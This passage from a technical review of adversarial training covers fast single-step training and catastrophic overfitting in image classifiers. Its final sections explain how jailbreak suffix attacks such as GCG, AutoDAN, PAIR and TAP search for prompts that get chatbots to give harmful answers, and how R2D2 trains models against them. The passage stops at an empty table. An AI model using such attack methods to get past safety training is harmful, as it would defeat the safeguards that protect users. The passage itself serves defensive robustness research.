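The attack takes m steps on each batch, but the weights change after every step, so each step uses a gradient from slightly outdated weights. Training for 1/m as many epochs keeps the total compute close to that of ordinary training.

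In tests by Wong and colleagues, free training took half as long per epoch as single-step training. But it gained less from the fast schedule and needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with 15 for single-step training. Reaching that accuracy took 17.4 minutes with free training and 6.3 minutes with single-step training.

### What happens when training collapses

Wong and colleagues called the failures in the table catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under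 PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step found perturbations almost as harmful as those from many steps. Afterwards, the FGSM attack used in training rarely fooled the network, so training on it no longer made the network robust.

The collapse is easy to detect because it removes robustness on the training images too, whereas the gradual robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described mainly affects new images. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against it dropped. For plain FGSM, this produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy, because training had ended early.

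Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Within one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step attack was too weak to detect the problem, and accuracy under it rose to 86%. Images classified by the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first.

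Pan also explains why training doesn't recover. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of earlier weights, which stayed robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this path, its gradient barely pushes the weights back towards the robust average.

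### Why one step stops being enough

A single step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear across the ball, but it can miss it if the gradient changes. Suppose the loss rises over the first 5/255 in the attack direction and falls after that. A single step of 8/255 jumps over the peak and may land where the loss is lower than at the clean image. An attack with steps of 2/255 reaches 4/255, then 6/255, and then turns back, so it stays near the peak. A network that trains only on the single-step perturbation can lower its loss at 8/255 without lowering the peak.

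Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for a collapsed network lay further inside the perturbation ball than those for a robust one. When Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular perturbation sizes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of collapse, in which a few training images have a lower loss after the attack than before it.

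Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the loss is to linear with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss and η is a random perturbation from the ε-ball. The cosine is 1 when the input gradients at the clean and randomly perturbed images point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

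The collapse also happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at 10/255, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

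The gradient can change more within a larger ball, so training needs more steps as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to a radius of 6/255, while random-start FGSM worked up to 9/255 and had 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. The table gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results for networks trained and tested at the same radius, without early stopping. They averaged five runs and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, using a 50-step attack with ten restarts. GradAlign is their fix for single-step training.

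| Training attack | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| Free training, eight replays | 77.92 | 45.90 | 48.10 | 0.00 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

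At 8/255, two-step training was only 1.6 points behind ten-step training. At 16/255, the two-step average of 9.92% had a standard deviation of 14 points, which means some runs collapsed and others didn't. Early stopping kept random-start FGSM from collapsing at 16/255, but the model reached only 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD under the same stopping rule. Early stopping hurt PGD, which reached 33.24% when trained to the end.

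The radius at which training collapses also depends on the images and the network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, random-start FGSM already had 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with VGG-16, an older type of network, but collapsed at 10/255.

On ImageNet at a radius of 6/255, two teams got opposite results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% for random-start FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues measured 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for random-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had too little compute to repeat their runs, so chance or small differences in the training setup may explain the disagreement.

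### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work by making the training perturbations more diverse. Plain FGSM moves almost every value by exactly ε, so the network trains only on perturbations at the corners of the ball and may become robust only to those.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether adversarial training needs perturbations from inside the ball. They ran ten-step PGD and pushed each finished perturbation to a corner, so the network never trained on an interior point. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training. They concluded that the important factor is a multi-step search for a good corner.

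They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller, because clipping removes part of the step. After clipping, the root-mean-square change to each value is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{1}{6\varepsilon}\alpha^3}$$

With a step size of α = 1.25ε, random-start FGSM produces a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.89ε per pixel, or about 7/255 at a radius of 8/255. The gradient predicts the loss better over shorter distances, so a single step is more reliable. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as random-start FGSM. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step.

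N-FGSM (de Jorge et al.) is strong evidence that perturbation size doesn't fully explain the collapse. It adds noise of up to 2ε to each value, takes a step of ε, and doesn't clip the result to the ball. If the noise doesn't affect the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or about 1.53ε. This is much larger than plain FGSM's ε, but training doesn't collapse.

De Jorge and colleagues found that the noise has to grow with the attack step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, and their plots of the loss surface support this.

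Single-step training may still need random variation in its perturbations, because the corner experiment only shows that training can do without interior perturbations when a ten-step attack chooses the corners. Teymourian and colleagues argue that varying the size of the perturbation prevents epsilon overfitting, because the network can't adapt to one fixed distance. Their evidence is mixed. When they removed the random step sizes from SORA, their single-step method, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the PathMNIST tissue images barely changed, from 45.56% to 45.35%. Training still used a random start, though, so some variation remained.

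### GradAlign, N-FGSM and SORA

GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss, λ times one minus the gradient alignment, to keep the loss close to linear inside the ball. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, although clean accuracy was only 23%. The penalty contains a gradient, so updating the model's weights requires the gradient of a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM. The value of λ also needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it from 0.2 to 0.632 at 8/255 to prevent collapse in a longer training run.

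N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign at a third of the compute, since adding noise takes almost no time. It doesn't clip the perturbation, because clipping would undo part of the attack. For example, if the noise has already moved a value to the edge of the ball, clipping cancels any further step in the same direction. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
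|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 44.11 | 28.66 | 18.4 |
| N-FGSM | 44.36 | 30.45 | 19.0 |

The usual noise level of 2ε doesn't always work. With a WideResNet-28-10 at 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to double it to 4ε.

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues published in June 2026, chooses its attack step by comparing the input gradient g at the random start with the input gradient g′ at the perturbed image. The second gradient is nearly free, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue one layer further to the image, as in free training. SORA then sets the maximum step for the next batch to

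$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

where v is a running average of sign(g)ᵀg′/‖g‖₁, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If v is 1 or more, SORA uses 2ε. For a linear loss, the two gradients are equal and v is 1. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255 as long as v is above about 0.68. It falls to about 10/255 when v is 0.5 and to 5/255 when v is 0.

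The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, can also warn of a collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

SORA's main advantage is that the same settings work on different datasets. At 8/255 on PathMNIST, it reached 35.54% AutoAttack accuracy, while N-FGSM with its standard settings reached 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%, and SORA's clean accuracy was nearly eight points higher. Teymourian and colleagues found a smaller advantage on standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, where many earlier single-step methods also avoid collapse.

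### The remaining gap to multi-step training

At 8/255, the best single-step methods nearly match multi-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty fast methods with the same network, schedule and data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

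| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, % | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 |

GradAlign took 80% as long as multi-step training and was 2.5 points less robust, so there is little reason to choose it at this radius. NuAT came within 0.4 points of multi-step training and took 42% as long. Multi-step training took 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues give a ratio of ten for ten-step PGD, but they count only the attack, not the weight updates that both methods also need.

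The benchmark keeps the weights that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out images, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. Plain FGSM, for example, scored 37.28% under AutoAttack, although it would normally end at zero. This selection can also fail to exclude weak networks. ELLE, a method that encourages a linear loss, had 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. At least one of its three runs must have produced a network with very little robustness, which the ten-step attack didn't detect.

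Pan's method resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops too far below its best value. The underlying single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it. With the reset, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training, at roughly half the compute. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM, because the running average also drifts away from the robust weights.

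These newer comparisons on CIFAR-10 use a radius of 8/255, and older evidence suggests that the gap between single-step and multi-step training is wider at larger radii. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results, GradAlign was 2.5 points less robust than ten-step PGD at 8/255 and 4.4 points less at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues found the same pattern for N-FGSM and suggest that a larger ball contains many more perturbations, which a multi-step attack can search more thoroughly. Using two attack steps with GradAlign raised robust accuracy at 16/255 only from 28.88% to 29.80%, still 3.4 points below ten-step training.

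## Where compute buys the most robustness: steps, model size or data

Using fewer attack steps can free compute for a larger network, more training images or longer training. Gowal and colleagues tested each of these on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time. Their baseline was a WRN-28-10 trained with ten attack steps at a radius of 8/255, which took about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores. It reached 50.80% robust accuracy under their strong combination of attacks, or 58.41% when trained with 500,000 extra images.

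The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, for each modification. The compute figures for attack steps and TRADES come from counting forward passes, as described earlier, and the figure for the larger network comes from training times.

| Change to the baseline | Compute, relative to baseline | Gain without extra images | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 1.5 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
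| Larger network, WRN-46-15 | 3.3 | +1.94 | +2.15 |
| Twice as many epochs | 2 | −0.64 | −1.43 |
| TRADES loss | 1.2 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | about 1 | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | about 1 | +0.8 | +1.13 |

The last two changes add almost no compute. Weight averaging only needs a second copy of the weights that slowly follows the trained ones, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for the usual ReLU activation. For training without extra images, the paper's appendix gives slightly different gains of 0.60 points for SiLU and 1.30 points for the averaging rate used in the final models.

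More attack steps and a larger network both improve robustness, but the gains are small for the compute they use. On average, extra steps add about 0.8 points per doubling of compute, and the larger network adds 1.1 or 1.2. Repeated runs of the baseline varied by about ±0.25 points, so the gain from 16 steps is about twice that variation. In Gowal and colleagues' appendix, robust accuracy without extra images was 47.75% with two steps, 47.91% with four, 50.05% with eight and 51.31% with 16.

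The shape of the larger network also matters. A WRN-28-20, twice as wide as the baseline, took around five hours to train, about as long as the deeper and narrower WRN-46-15. Without extra images, it gained only 0.98 points, about half as much as the deeper network.

Gowal and colleagues found that longer training made the networks less robust, even though they kept the weights that did best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues described this effect, known as robust overfitting.

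### Extra images at no extra compute

The 500,000 extra images added 7.6 points, far more than any other change. Part of this gain came from longer training, because the baseline with extra images processed twice as many images as the one without. When Gowal and colleagues cut the training with extra images to 200 epochs to match the number processed without them, the model reached 57.37%. Replacing repeated images with new ones therefore added about 6.6 points with the same training compute, not counting the work of collecting and labeling the new images.

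The extra images must resemble the CIFAR-10 images. Gowal and colleagues took them from a collection of 80 million small web images, choosing those that an ordinary classifier most confidently assigned to a CIFAR-10 class. In sets they selected themselves, going from 200,000 to 500,000 images raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, but a million images gave 58.89%. Fewer of the images further down the classifier's ranking show an object from the assigned class. With the original 500,000 extra images, raising their share of each training batch from 50% to 70% added another 0.95 points.

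A WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained with TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU, reached a robust accuracy of 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88% with them. These were records in 2020, 3.5 and 6.4 points above the previous best. With extra images, the same recipe gave 62.80% on the smaller WRN-28-10, so seven times as many parameters added 3.1 points.

### Ten steps on a small network or two on a larger one

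Training the WRN-28-10 with ten attack steps takes 1.5 hours, and training the larger WRN-46-15 with two steps should take about as long. The WRN-46-15 needs about five hours with ten steps. By the earlier count of forward passes, plain adversarial training takes 23 units of compute with ten steps and seven with two, so two steps should reduce the time to 5 × 7/23, or about 1.5 hours.

Gowal and colleagues did not train the larger network with two steps, so the last row of the table estimates its accuracy by assuming that it gains as much with two steps as with ten. All figures are percentages.

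| Network and steps | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ten steps | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| WRN-28-10, two steps | 87.84 | 47.75 | 92.34 | 53.93 |
| WRN-46-15, ten steps | 86.73 | 52.74 | 91.78 | 60.56 |
| WRN-46-15, two steps (estimate) | 89.72 | 49.69 | 93.19 | 56.08 |

Ten steps on the small network gives more robustness than the larger network, by 1.1 points without extra training images and 2.3 with them. But the larger network should be more accurate on clean images, by 4.9 and 2.3 points. Without extra images, the larger network classifies more images correctly overall unless an attacker perturbs more than about 81% of them. With extra images, that threshold falls to about 49%.

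The estimate may be too favorable to the larger network, because training with few steps can collapse and larger networks may be more prone to this. The time estimate for two steps is probably slightly too high, since reducing the number of steps cut the epoch times Wong and colleagues measured by more than the number of forward passes predicts. A two-step budget might therefore allow a slightly larger network, but the gains from size are too small for this to change the result.

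### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Ablations on one baseline can't predict the effect of a thousand times more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to more than 230 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10.

1. They varied the network, training eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters.
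2. They varied the number of training images from 5 million to 100 million. All were synthetic, and the networks saw almost every image only once.
3. They varied the quality of the images by using seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their sets ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.
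4. They kept the attack fixed at ten steps of 2/255 with a radius of 8/255, and the loss fixed at TRADES with β = 5. Label smoothing and weight averaging also stayed the same. The learning rate and batch size depended on the number of images.
5. They measured the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step attack and fitted a formula to it.

With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, their main formula and its fitted constants are

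$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so it sets a floor for the loss. Worse images raise that floor. They also make the second term smaller, so adding more of them helps less.

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss (L) to robust accuracy with a linear fit, accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75L. With perfect images, the loss floor of 0.48 gives the predicted plateau of about 90%. With their best generator, the floor is about 0.56, which gives about 84%. Better image generators would therefore raise the accuracy limit, while larger networks and more images only bring a model closer to it.

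Training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) is about 7,822 × N × D, so doubling the network size or the number of images doubles it. For a network with 100 million parameters and 100 million images from the best generator, doubling the network adds about 0.9 points of robust accuracy and doubling the images adds about 1.2, according to the formula. The exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are almost equal, so it is most efficient to increase both at about the same rate.

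The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16, was too large for its training data by this standard. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has less than a third as many parameters, on more images. The smaller network reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. The formula also suggests that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. That can be worthwhile because the smaller network takes less compute at inference.

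Their largest run trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy, the latter three points above the earlier record. By the compute formula, this took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

Matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90% because some attacked images no longer show their original class, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is almost a billion times the compute of their largest run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the prediction covers only one dataset and one family of networks. But their second formula, which describes the effect of poor images differently, gave a similar floor of 0.52 for perfect images.

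### The missing price of steps and radius

Bartoldson and colleagues did not vary the number of attack steps or the radius, so their scaling laws can't be used to judge whether ten steps at 8/255 is a good use of compute. The factor of 7,822 includes the compute for those ten steps.

Combining the laws with Gowal and colleagues' step counts gives a rough estimate. Cutting the attack from ten steps to two reduces a TRADES iteration from 27 units of compute to 11, so the same compute allows N × D to be about 2.5 times as large. If the model starts at 100 million parameters and the dataset at 100 million images, and both grow equally, the formula predicts a gain of about 1.4 points. In the ablations with extra images, however, the same cut in steps lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points.

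Increasing the number of steps to 16 raises the compute to 39 units. According to the formula, using that additional compute for a larger network and more images would add about 0.6 points, while 16 steps added 0.46 points in the ablations. The two uses of compute therefore seem to improve robustness about equally near ten steps. This assumes that results from plain adversarial training on a small network carry over to TRADES and hundreds of millions of synthetic images, which neither team tested.

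The scaling laws would also change at a different radius. The 90% plateau applies only to tests at 8/255, and the plateau should be higher at a smaller test radius.

### Longer training with fifty million images

Longer training becomes useful when there are enough different images to prevent overfitting. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images. These networks split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. The team used ten-step TRADES with β = 3 and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The table compares ViT-B/2 with the larger ViT-L/2. The relative training times come from the team's reported speeds, and accuracies are percentages.

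| Network | Epochs | Relative training time | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Tripling the small network's training time added 1.2 points of robust accuracy, while switching to the larger network added 0.9 points and took slightly more time. The difference is small, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. Doing both added 3.7 points with about 16 times the compute, a little under one point per doubling.

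Over 10,000 epochs, the network was trained on each synthetic image only about eight times, if an epoch is the usual 50,000 images. Gowal and colleagues' baseline without extra images was trained on each photograph 200 times, and this repetition probably explains why longer training hurt it.

Wu and colleagues also trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixes of images, keeping everything else the same. With only CIFAR-10's own images, clean accuracy was 77.16% and accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.85%. When 90% of the images were synthetic, they were 94.40% and 73.77%. Both measures rose by about 17 points with no increase in training compute, not counting the compute used to generate the images. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the gain for a WideResNet is likely to be smaller.

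### The best results in 2026

RobustBench ranks robust image classifiers by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, the WRN-94-16 from the scaling-law study ranked first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Gowal and colleagues' record-setting models from 2020 had fallen to 13th place for the one trained with extra images and 47th for the one trained without.

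All of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries relied on a network trained with at least 20 million synthetic images. Lower down the list, a PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50%, while Gowal and colleagues' much larger WRN-70-16, trained without extra data, reached 57.14%.

MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the trained WRN-94-16 to filter its internal features, ranked second. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 75.28%, but an attack designed to get past the added operation lowered it to 73.10%, just below the unmodified network. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2, which was not on the April leaderboard, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack. It would rank first unless a stronger attack lowered its accuracy by more than 1.26 points. All three models come from training with ten attack steps at 8/255, so a stronger training attack does not explain their higher accuracy.

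On ImageNet, the benchmark uses a smaller test radius of 4/255. According to Bunzel, the top entry is MeanSparse applied to a Swin-L, a type of vision transformer, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy. An adaptive attack may lower the AutoAttack figure, as it did on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard doesn't list how many attack steps each model used in training.

A larger training run that isn't on the leaderboard has probably reached higher robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) trained ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, on the web-scale image dataset DataComp-1B and beat the previous ImageNet robustness record by 11.4 points. Models from 2023 had already passed 55%, so ViT-g would be above 66%.

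Even the best robust networks make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the gap was 13.06 points, partly because the networks differed in design. When Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, the average gap was 8.52 points.

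## What radius and steps mean when the attack changes the text itself

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. An attacker can replace, insert or append tokens, but can't change one slightly. Adversarial training on text therefore needs other ways to limit the attack and measure how much searching it does.

### Why a token can't change a little

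A one-hot vector represents a token with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing a token with any other moves this vector by exactly √2 in the ℓ2 norm, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "terrible". At a given position, a radius below √2 therefore allows no replacements, and a radius of √2 allows all of them.

The model represents each token as an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Related words often have nearby embeddings, but nearby words aren't always interchangeable, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The drug is now safe" becomes "The drug is not safe."

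Gradients are also less useful for text. A gradient gives the direction in embedding space that would change the loss fastest, but a small step in that direction almost always ends at a point that matches no token. An attack that must produce text has to jump to another token's embedding, which may be far away and in a different direction. The gradient predicts the loss poorly after a long jump, just as it does after a single large step on an image. Some training methods perturb the embeddings directly, which takes far less compute, but the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text an attacker could type.

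### Substitutes for the radius

For images, the radius limits the attacker with a single number, and a small enough radius also keeps the correct label unchanged. The text equivalents of a radius count changes instead of measuring their size, and they rarely both limit the attacker with a single number and keep the correct label unchanged.

One substitute for the radius is the number of words an attacker may replace, with each replacement taken from a list of synonyms. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) names TextFooler, a 2020 attack, as an example of this approach. If a sentence has 20 words with five synonyms each, an attacker who may replace one word can produce 100 altered sentences, one who may replace up to two can produce 4,850, and one who may replace up to all 20 can produce about 3.7 quadrillion.

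The limit on replacements works like a radius, since an attacker allowed two replacements can still make any change possible with one. The synonym list helps preserve meaning, but a word's synonyms depend on the sentence. Replacing "riot" with "uprising" in "the film was a riot" turns praise into nonsense. A synonym list also excludes much of what a real attacker could do, such as adding a sentence.

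Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. As with ε-balls, a larger radius includes everything a smaller one does, but a small edit distance does little to ensure that two texts mean the same thing. Changing one character turns "now" into "not", while translating a request can change nearly every character and keep its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that translations and past-tense rewrites still get harmful answers from adversarially trained models. An edit radius large enough to include these rewrites would also include a huge number of texts with unrelated meanings.

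For chatbots, the usual limit is the number of tokens an attacker may append to a request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines the allowed attacks as all sequences of m tokens placed after an unchanged prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

Suffix length is more like the number of pixels an attacker may change than the distance each pixel may move. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack can shift the output by εmn, where ε is the most each input may change, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. Image researchers keep n fixed and vary ε, whereas with suffixes n varies and the vocabulary fixes how far each token can move.

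Appending text leaves the original request intact, but it can change the correct label in a classification task. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied attacks that append ten tokens to a text classifier's input. They designed two of their tasks so that the extra text couldn't change the label, and checked random samples from the other tasks by hand.

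A limit on suffix length also covers only attacks at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues trained spam classifiers against suffixes, large models also resisted attacks that inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted attacks that put them at the start. An ε-ball covers every position in an image, because it lets the attacker change every pixel.

Keeping the label unchanged matters less for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Hu and colleagues argue that a jailbreak prompt is best seen as a trigger for a harmful answer, not an input whose meaning the attack must preserve. The model should not give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt. On images, a large enough radius produces invalid examples, as Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255. But a longer jailbreak suffix doesn't make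 a harmful answer acceptable, so the practical limits on its length are compute and the amount of text the model can read.

### Search rounds and their cost

Text attacks use rounds of discrete search instead of gradient steps. The most common search in this work is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou et al. (2023). In each round, the attack uses a gradient to rank possible single-token changes, evaluates a sample of the promising ones with the model, and keeps the best. These evaluations are necessary because the gradient ranking is only approximate, and they use nearly all of the compute.

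R2D2, an adversarial training method for chatbots introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), uses five search rounds per example. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for the five rounds. That is 513 forward passes per round, probably one for the gradient and 512 for the candidates. Ten PGD steps on embeddings take ten forward and ten backward passes, so an R2D2 attack takes about 128 times as many passes.

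In the units used for image training, R2D2's attack takes as much compute as 857 ordinary weight updates on the same example, while a ten-step PGD attack takes about as much as seven.

Other recipes divide the compute differently. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used many rounds with few candidates, while Howe and colleagues increased the number of rounds during training. The table gives the search settings for each attacked example.

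| Training method | Search rounds | Candidates per round | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5 each time it updates an attack | about 512 | about 2,560 |
| Fu and colleagues | 150 | 64 | 9,600 |
| Howe and colleagues | 8, rising to 64 | 128 | 1,024, rising to 8,192 |

GCG changes one token per round, so replacing a whole suffix takes at least as many rounds as the suffix has tokens, just as PGD needs enough steps to cover its radius. Howe and colleagues began with about eight rounds for a ten-token suffix, so their earliest attacks couldn't replace every token.

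### How R2D2 reuses its attacks

Generating one GCG attack from scratch against a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. R2D2 avoids this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them throughout training. *HarmBench* credits the idea to research on fast adversarial training for images, including Shafahi and colleagues' free training, which carries a perturbation over from one batch to the next.

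1. Draw eight attacks from the pool, each paired with the harmful answer it should produce.
2. Improve each one with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the model with three losses. One makes the harmful answer less likely, another makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third is an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.
4. Return the improved attacks to the pool.
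5. After every 50 updates, replace a random 20% of the pool with new starting points, to keep the attacks varied.

Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 22 turns, or 111 search rounds, but the search restarts whenever the attack in that place is replaced. The model changes between an attack's turns, so the attack is slightly out of date when its next turn starts, as in free training. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

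Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes 166 million passes in total, 299 times as many as one of their own methods, which perturbs embeddings. That figure assumes 2,000 weight updates, but *HarmBench* describes 500. With 500 updates and eight attacks per update, the total would be about 10 million passes, or 82 million if each of the eight GPUs improved its own eight attacks. R2D2 would then take between 19 and 149 times as many passes as the embedding method.

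R2D2 made a chatbot very hard to attack with GCG. Across all of *HarmBench*'s harmful requests, GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The table compares attack success rates on standard requests, which need no accompanying text and don't involve copyrighted material. Zephyr 7B comes from the same base model as the R2D2 model but had no adversarial training. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request.

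| Attack | Zephyr 7B, % | R2D2, % |
|---|---|---|
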